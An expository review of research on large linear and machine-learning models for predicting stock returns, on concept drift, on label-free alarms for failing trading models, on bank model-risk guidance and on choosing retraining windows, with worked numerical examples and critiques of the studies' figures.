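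A linear model of returns performs worst when it has as many features as months of training data. With 12 of each, only one set of coefficients fits the training returns exactly, and it usually includes large coefficients whose effects cancel out in those 12 months but not afterwards. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit exactly. Ridge regression with a tiny penalty picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which makes the forecasts less extreme. Kelly and colleagues prove that if a model only approximates the true relationship and the penalty is well chosen, the expected Sharpe ratio rises with the number of features. Their proof assumes that the true relationship never changes.

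They also compare the large model with a ridge regression on the 15 original predictors, using the same heavy penalty (*z* = 1,000). The information ratio in the table is the Sharpe ratio of the part of the return that holding the market does not explain.

| Training window | Model | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
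| 12 months | 12,000 features | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | 15 predictors | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 features | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | 15 predictors | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The large model had a higher information ratio than the 15-predictor model with the two longer windows, and a milder worst month with every window. Its Sharpe ratio was no better. Shrinkage made a much bigger difference than size. With almost no penalty and a 12-month window, the 15-predictor model had a Sharpe ratio of −0.11.

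In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, the same three researchers report that complexity also helps in foreign stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates.

### A negative R² with a positive Sharpe ratio

Out-of-sample R² is one minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared returns. A forecast of zero every month has an R² of zero, so a negative R² means the model's errors were larger than that forecast's. Most of the models Kelly and colleagues tested had a negative R², but many still made money.

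This can happen because forecasts of the wrong size lower R², while multiplying every forecast by the same positive number doesn't change the Sharpe ratio. Suppose that monthly returns average zero and 1% of their variance is predictable. A perfect forecast of that part has an R² of 1%, and trading in proportion to it gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.34. If a model multiplies every forecast by *k*, the R² becomes 1% × (2*k* − *k*²), which is −80% when *k* = 10. The Sharpe ratio is still 0.34 because positions ten times as large raise both the average return and its standard deviation tenfold.

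Random errors in the forecasts do more harm than errors of scale. If the forecasts are the right size but contain noise whose variance is 5% of the variance of returns, the R² is −4% and the Sharpe ratio falls to about 0.14. So a negative R² can come from a harmless error of scale or from noise that badly hurts the strategy's performance. The lightly penalised 15-predictor model had an R² of −9,764% and lost money.

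### Is it only momentum?

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, disputes what the model learned. When a regression has more features than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how closely each past month's predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is roughly

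Similarity = exp(−*γ*²*d*²/2)

where *γ* is the bandwidth and *d* is the distance between the two months' predictors. With a bandwidth of 2, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.82, and a squared distance of 0.5 gives 0.37.

Dividend yields and interest rates move slowly, so in a 12-month window the month most similar to the present is usually the last one. The forecast therefore gives recent returns the most weight, and the resulting strategy follows momentum, buying after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, every past month is less like the present, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes a smaller position. Nagel argues that the regression would produce these trades whether or not momentum was profitable.

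To test this, Nagel used a rule that requires no training. It takes a weighted sum of the past 12 monthly returns, with weights falling from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides it by the average variance of the predictors. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model with almost no penalty. Once Nagel accounted for the rule's returns as well as the market's, the large model's excess return fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant (*t* = 0.9).

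Nagel then scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each month's unexpected change. This removes most of their information about returns but preserves how slowly they move and when they are volatile. The model's information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23.

Nagel also added a random component to the market's returns that made them tend to reverse. The model kept following momentum and lost money. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added component gives each month's return a correlation of only about −0.1 with the previous month's. A correlation estimated from 12 months has a standard error of about 0.3, so no method could have learned the reversal from 12 months of returns. However, no method could have learned from them that momentum works, either.

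### The missing constant

Kelly and colleagues' regression has no intercept, the constant term that lets a forecast equal the average past return. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) add an intercept and subtract each feature's average. The forecast is then the average return in the training window plus a correction from the features, and the penalty shrinks only the correction. Across a wide range of penalties and windows, the forecasts closely follow that average and do not beat it. With a 12-month window, the average is a simple momentum signal. Guo, Huang and colleagues also attribute the model's success before 1975 and its failure afterwards to the average.

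They also argue that a model's size should be measured by its effective degrees of freedom, or how strongly its fitted values respond to the training data, rather than by its number of features. A model with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty has about one degree of freedom, since it can only fit an average. A model with 15 unpenalised features and an intercept has 16. A model trained on 12 months of returns can have at most 12, because 12 returns cannot determine more than 12 numbers. By this measure, the 12,000-feature model is smaller than an ordinary 15-predictor regression on ten years of data, so its results are weak evidence about models that are actually more flexible.

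Nagel summarises two criticisms of the averaging. Berk (2023) points out that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights, so no single strategy earned them. Buncic (2025) averages the forecasts before computing performance, and performance no longer improves with model size.

### The reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that these challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. Seminar slides from Seoul National University, titled *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), list their main answers:

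- They left out the intercept on purpose, because a model with one tends to learn ordinary momentum.
- Averaging the forecasts of many small models creates an ensemble, which is in effect a complex model.
- Small models may have higher Sharpe ratios, but their information ratios are much lower.
- Nagel's rule is a "distillation", a short summary of what the complex model does.

They also replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved as slowly but had no link to returns, and the profit disappeared. Nagel responds that these predictors had constant volatility, which removes the volatility timing. When he scrambled the predictors but preserved the changes in volatility, most of the profit remained.

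Nagel's argument about 12-month windows is more convincing. If the profit survives when most of the predictors' information is gone, the model cannot have depended much on that information. The distillation argument partly weakens the comparison of information ratios, because Nagel designed the simple rule after seeing how the large model behaved. But a summary of a trading pattern doesn't show that the model learned the pattern from returns. Kelly and colleagues' own theory also predicts a much lower Sharpe ratio than they measured. Nagel notes that in their example with ten features per month of data, the achievable Sharpe ratio is 0.05. If that is a monthly figure, it is about 0.17 a year, compared with 0.47 in the data.

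Nagel accepts that large models, with suitable shrinkage, may still help when there is more data to learn from, and points to research on portfolios of many stocks. In that research, models trained on 360 months of data had much higher Sharpe ratios than models trained on 12 months, as we would expect if they were really learning.

Even with many stocks, the kind of shrinkage matters. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares a method that uses every feature a little with one that selects only a few, training both on 180 months. As the number of features grew, the first method's average return levelled off. The selective method kept improving, but it had the higher Sharpe ratio only when the researchers went far beyond 1,000 features per month of data, to 2.4 million features.

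### When the true coefficients change

Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, drop the assumption that the relationship between features and returns stays the same. Posterior drift is another name for concept shift. For independent features with equal variance, they show that

Expected return of the strategy = *f* × sum over features of (training coefficient × later coefficient)

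where *f* is between 0 and 1 and depends on the model's size and penalty. If every true coefficient shrinks to 60% of its old value, the expected return falls by 40%. If the coefficients are all the same size and half of them change sign, it falls to zero. Because *f* does not depend on the drift, the same proportional change in the coefficients costs a small and a large model the same share of their expected return.

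Even in theory, whether larger models are more fragile depends on the measure. With *c* features per observation, where *c* is above 1, and almost no penalty, the forecast error contains only 1/*c* of the squared change in the coefficients, or 2% for a model with 50 features per observation. Such a model recovers only about 2% of the signal to begin with, so its forecasts depend little on the old coefficients. When Coqueret and Laguerre compute Sharpe ratios instead, drift does more damage to models with more features than observations, and the damage is greatest when the signal is weak, as it is in stock returns.

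They then rerun the market-timing strategy with 600 features and 12-month windows and report the results for six 15-year periods. With a bandwidth of 2 and a light penalty, the average monthly return was 7.24% in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989. These figures are useful for comparing periods, but they don't show what an investor would earn, because the strategy has no fixed position size. Kelly and colleagues also measure the market's return in units of its recent volatility, so if Coqueret and Laguerre did the same, the percentages are not ordinary returns. The Sharpe ratio avoids both problems. It was at most about 0.3 over the full sample, compared with the 0.44 that Coqueret and Laguerre cite for holding the US market from 1926 to 2020.

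The bandwidth controls how sharply the features bend. Under Nagel's similarity formula, two months at a squared distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78 with a bandwidth of 1, 0.37 with a bandwidth of 2, and 0.02 with a bandwidth of 4. At high bandwidths no past month counts as similar to the present, so the forecasts and positions shrink towards zero. That fits the results, in which larger bandwidths gave steadier returns that were close to zero.

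Kelly and colleagues describe their results as insensitive to the bandwidth between 0.5 and 2. Coqueret and Laguerre find that the best value changes over time. With a light penalty, an analyst in 1974 would probably have chosen 1, expecting about 5% a month, and then earned less than 1% over the next 15 years. To see what an investor could really have achieved, they chose each period's bandwidth from the results of the period before, and compared this with a ridge regression on the 15 original predictors:

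| Model | Penalty | Worst 15-year period | Best 15-year period | Average of the six periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors | Light | −49.3% | 21.0% | −2.6% |
| 600 features | Light | −6.8% | 23.5% | 6.5% |
| 15 predictors | Heavy | −0.4% | 15.3% | 6.8% |
| 600 features | Heavy | 0.5% | 18.9% | 5.7% |

With a light penalty, the small model was far more fragile, partly because 15 predictors and 12 months put it near the point where coefficients become extremely large. With a heavy penalty, the two models did about equally well, and the large model's worst period was slightly better than the small model's. Neither result suggests that the larger model degrades more.

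Coqueret and Laguerre also try to measure how much the drift itself reduces the strategy's profit. They generate artificial returns from the model's own estimated coefficients, so that the relationship no longer changes between training and trading, and the strategy becomes much more profitable. This probably overstates the effect of drift, because the artificial returns contain no random noise beyond the model's forecasts, so the experiment removes most of the noise as well as the change in coefficients.

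### Evidence from loans

*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) compares model sizes more directly, using credit rather than trading. Lukas trained six models on 75,088 loans from the online lender Lending Club, made in 2011–2012, to predict which borrowers would default. Lukas then tested the models, without retraining, on loans from 2013–2014 and 2015–2016. The smallest was a logistic regression with eight inputs, including income, credit score and interest rate. The largest was FT-Transformer, the neural network for tables that Le Grice used on stocks.

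From the training years to 2015–2016, AUROC fell by 0.039 for the transformer and by 0.020 for a boosted-tree model, but rose by 0.020 for the logistic regression. Lukas concludes that the models with the most capacity were the most fragile.

Lukas measured each drop from the model's performance on its training loans, not on held-out loans from the same period, so the drops include overfitting, which is usually greater in flexible models. Lukas gives one set of settings for the transformer and does not describe a search for better ones. The logistic regression may also have benefited from using the interest rate as an input. Lending Club set each rate using its own assessment of the borrower, so if that assessment improved after 2012, the input improved too.

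Lukas names the most stable model the winner, even if another model scores higher on the later data. In a hospital example from the same paper, a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care fell from 0.954 to 0.760, while a logistic regression went from 0.733 to 0.739. The logistic regression therefore wins, although the neural network still scored higher in the later years.

For the loans, the later scores have to be worked out from the figures Lukas gives:

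- The transformer started at 0.720 and lost 0.039, so it scored 0.681 in 2015–2016. Its lowest score in any of the three periods was 0.671.
- The logistic regression never scored below 0.674. It gained 0.020 from the training years to 2015–2016, so it must have scored at least 0.694 by then.
- The boosted trees had a training score similar to the transformer's, which would put them at about 0.70 in 2015–2016.

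The logistic regression beat the transformer on the later loans by at least 0.013. But the boosted trees probably did about as well as the logistic regression, and they are far more flexible. The gap between the logistic regression and the transformer is only 0.003 when measured by the lowest score.

Lukas also reports a counterexample, in which models learned to predict income from 1994 US census data on men and were then tested on women. The neural network's AUROC rose by 0.025 to 0.88, while the logistic regression's fell by 0.017 to 0.80. This shift is between groups of people rather than periods, but the result shows that extra capacity can help a model cope with new data.

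Lukas's wider survey of 15 fields adds little about trading, because its entry on stock returns compares two rules for building a portfolio, an equal split of money between assets and a mathematically optimised one, rather than forecasting models of different sizes. Le Grice's stock test gave no simple ranking by size. The logistic regression did worst, but the boosted trees beat the transformer.

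### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would vary size within one kind of model, for example a neural network with a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million parameters. Comparing a transformer with a logistic regression changes the size, inputs and training method at once. Each size would need its own best shrinkage penalty, because the market-timing results depend more on shrinkage than on the number of features.

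Models of every size should also get the same tuning budget, say 50 settings. Picking the best of many versions inflates the holdout score, so a transformer tuned 50 times would otherwise seem to degrade more than a logistic regression fitted once, even if the market hadn't changed.

The test would have to cover several market shifts, such as 2008, 2020, 2022 and 2024, because a single shift can favour larger or smaller models by luck. It would also need some calm periods as a control. Forecasts for hundreds of stocks a day would make the scores precise enough to compare. The same portfolio rule and trading costs should apply to every model size. The benchmarks should include a plain average of past returns and a volatility-timed momentum rule, since those account for much of the market-timing result.

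For each model size and market shift, researchers should report the same-period holdout score, the later score, the drop between them, the worst-regime score and the Sharpe ratio after costs. A large model can lose more AUROC than a small one and still score higher in the later period, so a trader could not choose between them from the drop alone.

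## Can a failing model be detected before it loses money?

Two kinds of evidence could help a trader detect a failing model before it loses money. The model's inputs, its scores, and anything computed from them, such as an estimate of how uncertain each forecast is, are available every day. Outcomes show directly whether the forecasts were right, but they arrive late. If a model ranks stocks by their predicted returns over the next 20 trading days, nobody can check today's ranking for about a month.

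Sanderink tested both kinds of warning on the stock ranker described earlier, and proved a limit on what the first kind can do.

### What inputs and scores can reveal

Sanderink trained a second model to predict the ranker's errors. A stock's error is the gap between its predicted percentile and the percentile its return reaches, so a stock ranked at the 90th percentile that ends at the 40th has an error of 0.50. The second model uses only inputs known on the day and works fairly well for individual stocks. *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink's first paper on this ranker, reports that in the locked period that began in January 2024, the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted uncertainty had an average error of 0.427, compared with 0.253 for the lowest fifth.

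It seems natural to average these uncertainties over all stocks each day and stop trading when the average is high. Sanderink proves that this cannot work if the inputs look the same and only their link to returns has changed:

1. The uncertainty estimate for each stock depends only on that day's inputs.
2. If two regimes produce the same inputs equally often, they also produce the same uncertainty estimates equally often.
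3. Any statistic that combines those estimates, such as their average, their spread or their trend over a month, then behaves the same way in both regimes.
4. An alarm that goes off on 10% of days in the old regime also goes off on 10% of days in the new one. It is right on 90% of old days and 10% of new ones, an average of 50%, which a coin toss would match.

In practice the inputs usually change a little, and the general form of the bound allows for that:

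Best possible accuracy = (1 + δ) / 2

Accuracy here is the average of the alarm's accuracy on old-regime days and its accuracy on new-regime days. δ is the largest difference between the two regimes in the probability of any event that the inputs can describe. Suppose the event that differs most is average volatility above 30%, which happens on 10% of days in the old regime and 30% in the new one. Then δ is 0.2, and no alarm built from the inputs can exceed 60% accuracy.

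The same argument applies to measures of input drift and of disagreement between two models, because both depend only on the inputs. But the argument concerns all the inputs together, so an alarm could still detect volatility becoming more correlated across stocks, even if each stock's own volatility looks normal.

Sanderink acknowledges that the core of the result is not new. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also states that, without outcomes, a monitor can detect only changes that show in the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test in which only the link to outcomes changed, and none of its warning measures moved. Fraud is the standard example of such a change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes criminals who keep their transactions statistically similar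 to legitimate ones while changing the fraud itself. Competition between traders could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

### A test on images

Sanderink illustrated the bound with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An image classifier trained on clean photographs classified 94% of the clean test images correctly. Sanderink also tested it on 95 batches of 10,000 corrupted images, covering 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Sanderink counted a batch as broken if the classifier's average loss was more than twice its loss on clean images, and 78 batches met this definition. The average predicted uncertainty separated broken batches from the others with an AUROC of 0.955.

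In the second test, Sanderink kept the 10,000 clean images and reassigned the labels at random 95 times. The classifier's loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.3, but the uncertainties stayed the same because the images did not change. The AUROC was exactly 0.500. Seven other published methods for estimating accuracy without labels also scored 0.500, though they had scored at least 0.998 on the corrupted images.

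The second result follows from the design, since a number that never changes can't be used to tell batches apart. It illustrates the theorem but isn't independent evidence for it. The first result is also weak evidence about stocks, because averaging over 10,000 unrelated images removes far more noise than averaging over 84 stocks that move together. If the uncertainty estimates of 100 stocks have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, their average is only about as precise as an average over five independent stocks. Sanderink did not run the image test with small or correlated batches, so a weak result on stocks could come from a change in the rules or from too little data.

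### Which warnings worked on stocks

The ranker failed in 2021 and 2024, when its average RankIC for 90-day returns fell to about −0.07 and about zero, respectively. The declines were smaller at the 20-day horizon used for trading, where average RankIC was 0.072 in the development period, −0.040 from January to September 2021, and −0.013 from March to July 2024.

Sanderink's main alarm is a trust score between 0 and 1. It depends almost entirely on an average of past 20-day RankICs that gives recent ones more weight. The average uses only returns already known on that day. The score is reduced slightly when the inputs drift or when a second ranker disagrees with the first. Trading stops when the score falls below 0.2.

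Sanderink measured the warnings against two different targets, which the next table separates. The first is whether the latest ranking that the trader could check had worked, meaning that the RankIC of the scores from 20 trading days earlier was positive. The second is whether today's ranking will work. (The trust score is a rescaled version of the index in the first row.)

| Warning signal | AUROC, latest checkable ranking | AUROC, today's ranking |
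|---|---|---|
| Index of past RankIC | 0.721 | 0.523 |
| Average predicted uncertainty | 0.526 | 0.55 |
| Market volatility over 21 days | 0.596 | not reported |
| VIX percentile | 0.449 | not reported |

Sanderink's headline figure of 0.721 is much less useful to a trader than it looks. The index averages past RankICs, and its target is the most recent of them. Consecutive RankICs share 19 of their 20 days of returns, so the average agrees with the latest value almost automatically. A trader needs to know whether today's ranking will succeed, and the index scores 0.523 at predicting that, barely better than chance. Sanderink describes the 0.721 as a measure of persistence rather than forecasting skill.

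Average uncertainty did no better. It reached an AUROC of 0.750 on today's ranking between January and May 2024, when the inputs were shifting, but that period has only 84 trading days and about four separate 20-day outcomes.

The VIX figure of 0.449 may reflect a data error. Sanderink puts the VIX at the 97th percentile of its past year, on average, in the first half of 2023. But the VIX averaged about 26 in 2022 and mostly stayed below 20 in early 2023, so it should have ranked near the bottom. If the percentiles are wrong, the comparison of the ranker's results in calm and volatile thirds is also unreliable, because it uses the same percentiles.

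The suspect percentiles also affect a comparison over eight periods between 2018 and 2024. The trust score was right in seven periods and a VIX rule in five, but the VIX rule's three errors were all false alarms in 2019 and 2023. The scoring method also favors the trust score. It counts 2018 as a correct decision to trade because the trust score averaged above 0.2, even though the alarm stopped trading on 62% of days in a year when the ranker worked well.

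### A faster alarm from partial outcomes

A trader can partly check a 20-day forecast after five days. Sanderink's faster alarm does this by comparing each day's scores with returns over the next five days. Those days are a quarter of the forecast period, so if daily returns are independent, the five-day and 20-day returns have a correlation of about 0.5.

The alarm smooths these five-day RankICs and adds up the shortfalls using CUSUM (cumulative sum). Each day, it takes the usual RankIC, subtracts the new one and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Suppose the usual RankIC is 0.06 and the allowance is 0.02. Readings of 0.01, −0.03 and 0.02 add 0.03, 0.07 and 0.02, for a total of 0.12. A good reading of 0.15 then reduces the total by 0.11, leaving 0.01. A single bad day has little effect, but a run of mediocre ones eventually sets off the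 alarm.

Sanderink judged this alarm on "breaks", periods of at least three days when the five-day average of the ranker's daily RankIC was in the bottom 30% of its development values. The alarm had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for the slower average of 20-day RankICs. (The 0.721 in the table is for a different target.) In the locked period, the alarm scored 0.775 and the slower average 0.685.

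In the development period, 21 breaks came without unusual drift in the inputs beforehand. With the same limit on false alarms, the faster alarm caught ten of these breaks, fewer than half, and the slower one caught five. When both caught a break, the faster one was typically 25 trading days earlier.

Over the whole sample, 23 of the 39 breaks came without such drift, and Sanderink treats these as changes in the rules. This classification is weak because a break counts as visible in the inputs if average drift over the previous 20 days was above its usual level. Roughly half of all 20-day periods chosen at random would meet that test, so the 16 visible breaks (41%) are no evidence that drift gives warning. Adding the drift measure to the slow index also didn't make the index's warnings come earlier.

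### What stopping cost

Sanderink simulated a version of the strategy that held cash whenever the trust score was below 0.2. The "cap" in the table cuts a position's weight by 30% if its predicted uncertainty is in the top 15% that day. Volatility sizing gives more volatile stocks less weight.

| Policy | Sharpe, whole period | Sharpe, final period | Largest fall, March–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
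| No alarm | 2.730 | 1.650 | −7.4% |
| Alarm only | 1.928 | −0.322 | −7.4% |
| Alarm and volatility sizing | 1.886 | 0.375 | −8.4% |
| Alarm, volatility sizing and cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | −6.7% |

The alarm alone lowered the Sharpe ratio and did not reduce the worst fall. The full policy reduced that fall by 0.7 percentage points, in a crisis period with only three monthly returns. The final-period Sharpe ratios are calculated from five months, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 and their ranking means very little.

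The whole-period figures are more reliable. The alarm kept the strategy in cash on 47% of days. If a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 2.73 sat out a random 47% of months, the average return would fall by 47% but the standard deviation by only about 17%, so the expected ratio would be about 1.74. With the real alarm, the ratio was 1.93. Based on 90 monthly returns, that is too close to 1.74 to show that the alarm's timing was better than chance.

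The alarm in *When Alpha Breaks* allowed trading on 1,171 days, and 937 of them (80%) had a positive RankIC, compared with 66% of all days. It stopped trading on the other 1,047 days, but 527 of those also had a positive RankIC, so about half of the stops were false alarms.

Even a correct alarm can cost money, because RankIC covers every stock while the portfolio holds only the top and bottom ten. From January 2024 to February 2025 the average 20-day RankIC was 0.010, yet the strategy without an alarm had a Sharpe ratio of 2.34, helped by one month with a return of 64%. A trader who stopped trading because the ranking had deteriorated would have missed those gains.

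These profits are probably overstated. Sanderink chose the AI stocks knowing which themes later did well, and warns that this may inflate the returns. Not trading a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would cost much less than the table suggests.

### Two papers, two baselines

The earlier paper, *When Alpha Breaks*, appeared in March 2026 and presents the same policy as a success. According to its abstract, the full policy has the best risk-adjusted performance when compared with the alarm plus volatility sizing. The Sharpe ratio rises from 0.375 to 0.925 in the final period but falls slightly, from 1.886 to 1.877, over the whole period. Since both policies use the alarm, this comparison measures only the value of the cap and cannot show whether a trader should use the alarm at all.

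The March paper's table lists the strategy without an alarm at 2.730 and 1.650, but these figures are described as not directly comparable with those for the strategy with an alarm, because the alarm keeps it in cash so often. That is a poor reason to set the comparison aside, because the time in cash is the alarm's drawback. The later paper, from July 2026, makes the comparison and acknowledges that both versions without an alarm had higher Sharpe ratios. Sanderink defends the alarm there as insurance, and as a signal that a firm with several strategies could use to move money between them.

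The March paper also reports inconsistent figures. Its introduction gives whole-period Sharpe ratios of 0.884 for the full policy and 0.817 for its baseline, but its abstract gives 1.877 and 1.886. It describes the final period as 14 months, but according to the July paper, the policy comparison includes only five complete months from that period.

### Delay against false alarms

Every alarm based on outcomes needs a threshold for how much poor performance will trigger it. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets a failing model trade for longer.

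Suppose a ranker's true RankIC falls from 0.05 to zero. With about 86 stocks, one day's measured RankIC has a variance of about 0.0116, or a standard deviation of 0.108, twice the size of the drop. If daily readings were independent, the average over *n* days would have a variance of 0.0116/*n*. The drop would then reach *z* standard errors after

Days needed = *z*² × 0.0116 / 0.05²

For two standard errors, the time needed would be 4 × 0.0116 / 0.0025, or about 19 trading days, if the daily readings were independent. But daily readings of a 20-day RankIC overlap heavily. Sanderink measured a correlation of 0.847 between one day's reading and the next, which multiplies the time needed by (1 + 0.847)/(1 − 0.847), or about 12, and raises it to 224 trading days. The first outcomes take another 20 trading days to arrive, so the trader waits almost a year.

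| Threshold, in standard errors | Chance of a false alarm at one check | Days, independent readings | Days, overlapping readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 8 | 92 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 13 | 152 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 19 | 224 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 42 | 504 |

These delays are optimistic for two reasons. First, after the stated number of days, the average has only an even chance of having crossed the threshold. An 80% chance at two standard errors takes about 450 days. Second, the assumed variance may be too low. Sanderink elsewhere reports a ratio of average RankIC to its standard deviation that implies a daily standard deviation of about 0.18, which would nearly triple every figure in the last two columns.

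False alarms also accumulate with repeated checks. If each check has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over 12 independent checks in a year when nothing is wrong is about 24%.

One of Sanderink's proposed rules for live trading, an alert when the four-week average of weekly RankIC falls below 0.03, shows how hard the compromise is. If weekly readings have a standard deviation of 0.108, the standard deviation of their four-week average is 0.054. A working model with a true RankIC of 0.05 would then trigger the alert about 36% of the time, and a model with no predictive power would trigger it about 71% of the time.

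By Sanderink's own calculation, detecting the smaller drop of 0.028 seen in the data would take 722 trading days, nearly three years. Detecting it within 30 days would require about 2,070 stocks. Sanderink concludes that this data set can't support a system that tries to time the decay of the ranker's edge.

The delay matters less if the model's edge disappears than if it reverses. A ranker with no skill loses only its trading costs on average, about 1% a year for this strategy, though it still takes risk for no reward. A reversal loses more money but is easier to detect. If RankIC falls from 0.05 to −0.05, the drop is twice as large as a fall to zero, so detecting it takes a quarter as long, or about 56 trading days with overlapping readings. The trader still loses money during those days and while waiting for the first outcomes.

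### A live failure in April 2026

Sanderink ran a version of the system on simulated trades in March and April 2026. On 13 March, three days after the first model went into use, the input check detected that stocks' recent volatility had moved far from the training data, with a drift measure of 1.93 against a critical level of 0.50. Sanderink switched to a retrained model on 30 March, after RankIC had averaged about −0.145 for the quarter.

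On 2 April the US announced broad tariffs. The next week's RankIC was −0.604, but the trust score was still 0.33, above the cut-off for trading. By 13 April the score had fallen to 0.247, and poor outcomes and drifting inputs together led the system to cut its positions to about 15% of their normal size. From 30 March to 20 April the simulated long-short portfolio lost 13.7%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%.

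The input alarm went off before the loss, but it can't have predicted the tariffs. It went off because the market already differed from the training data, and would have done so whether or not a failure followed. The failure itself triggered the outcome alarm, which therefore came after much of the loss. Sanderink warns that the episode covers only four weekly signals and was affected by data and order-matching errors, so it can't establish how well either alarm works.

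### What bank supervisors expect

Through 2025, the main US supervisory guidance for banks that trade on models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. It made ongoing monitoring a core part of validating a model, alongside reviewing its design and comparing its forecasts with outcomes. For models with long forecast horizons, supervisors also expected banks to add early-warning measures, because waiting for full outcomes takes too long. Sanderink's five-day RankIC is a measure of this kind.

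On 17 April 2026 three banking agencies replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC, which supervises national banks, describes the new approach in *Model Risk Management* (2026) as based on risk, so a bank should take more care with models that could do more harm.

The new guidance is also weaker. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency, said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). A bank can therefore choose its own balance between delayed detection and false alarms.

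Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. The guidance would therefore cover a bank's tree-based stock ranker but not a language model that reads the news and places trades.

A separate framework from the OCC (2026) partly fills that gap. It is for examiners reviewing what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in banks' ordinary business, including market activities, and it has a section on performance monitoring. Newsroom America reported on 4 November that the framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. None of these documents is addressed to independent hedge funds, which run many of the models discussed here and set their own rules for when to stop using them.

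## Does retraining or regime-aware training restore performance?

Whether retraining can restore a model's performance depends on why the model failed. If the edge was never real, retraining can't create one. Guo and colleagues reran Kelly and colleagues' market-timing model with 60-month, 120-month and expanding windows and found no robust timing ability. If other traders have used up the edge, a retrained model will learn that the signal is weaker, which may prevent some losses but won't bring the profit back.

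When a model fails because the market changed, each remedy assumes a particular kind of change. Retraining on recent data suits a market where the relationship between the model's inputs and what it predicts changed once and then stayed the same. Training a separate model for each regime suits a market that returns to earlier conditions. Other methods look for signals that work in every regime, or assume that the relationship changes slowly enough for a model to follow.

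### How much old data to keep

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that training only on data from after a market change can be a mistake. Old data bias the estimate towards a relationship that no longer holds, but discarding them leaves fewer observations, which increases the estimate's variance.

For one input, one change and normally distributed data, they derive the expected squared error of the next forecast:

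Expected squared error = σ² + ω²(β₁ − β₂)² × *v*₁(*v*₁ + 2) / (*v*(*v* + 2)) + σ² / (*v* − 2)

β₁ and β₂ are the input's coefficients before and after the change, ω² is the variance of the input, and σ² is the variance of the returns that the input can't explain. The training data contain *v* observations, of which *v*₁ come from before the change. The first term is unavoidable noise, the second is the bias and the third is the variance.

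Suppose a signal's coefficient changed from +0.1 to −0.1 one year ago, and σ² and ω² are both 1. Used correctly, a signal of this strength gives a hit rate of about 53%. A model trained on the past year (252 days) has no bias, and its variance term is 1/250, or 0.40%. If the model is trained on the past five years, 1,008 of its 1,260 days come from before the change. Its variance term is only 0.08%, but its bias term is 0.04 × 0.64, or 2.56%. The table adds two milder cases.

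| Coefficient before and after | Extra error, one year of data | Extra error, five years of data | Extra error, always forecasting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then −0.1 | 0.40% | 2.64% | 1.00% |
| 0.1, then 0.06 | 0.40% | 0.18% | 0.36% |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.40% | 0.08% | 1.00% |

After the reversal, the model trained on five years of data does worse than a forecast of zero. But if the signal has only lost 40% of its strength, including the older data more than halves the error, and a model trained on the past year alone does slightly worse than a forecast of zero.

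Squared error can also favour a training window that is worse for a trader. If a weaker signal goes from +0.03 to −0.03, the five-year model has a lower error than the one-year model, 0.31% against 0.40%. But its estimated coefficient has the wrong sign about 74% of the time, compared with 32% for the one-year model.

Models trained on rolling windows recover slowly after a market relationship reverses. A five-year window holds equal amounts of old and new data two and a half years after the reversal, and until then the model will usually predict the wrong direction. An expanding window that began ten years before the reversal takes ten years to reach the same balance.

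In practice, nobody knows exactly when a market changed or by how much. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a standard test dated a small change to observation 16 of 100, on average, when it happened at 25. Calculating the best training window from the estimated date and size generally gave slightly worse forecasts than dropping all data before the estimated date. For small changes, averaging the forecasts of models trained on many different windows worked better, and doesn't require a date.

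### Choosing the window in real markets

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) add model size to this trade-off in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, since a flexible model needs more data and so has to be trained on older data. They forecast the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 129 inputs between January 1990 and November 2016. During the three recessions in that period, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months did better in more than half of the industries than a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on all past data.

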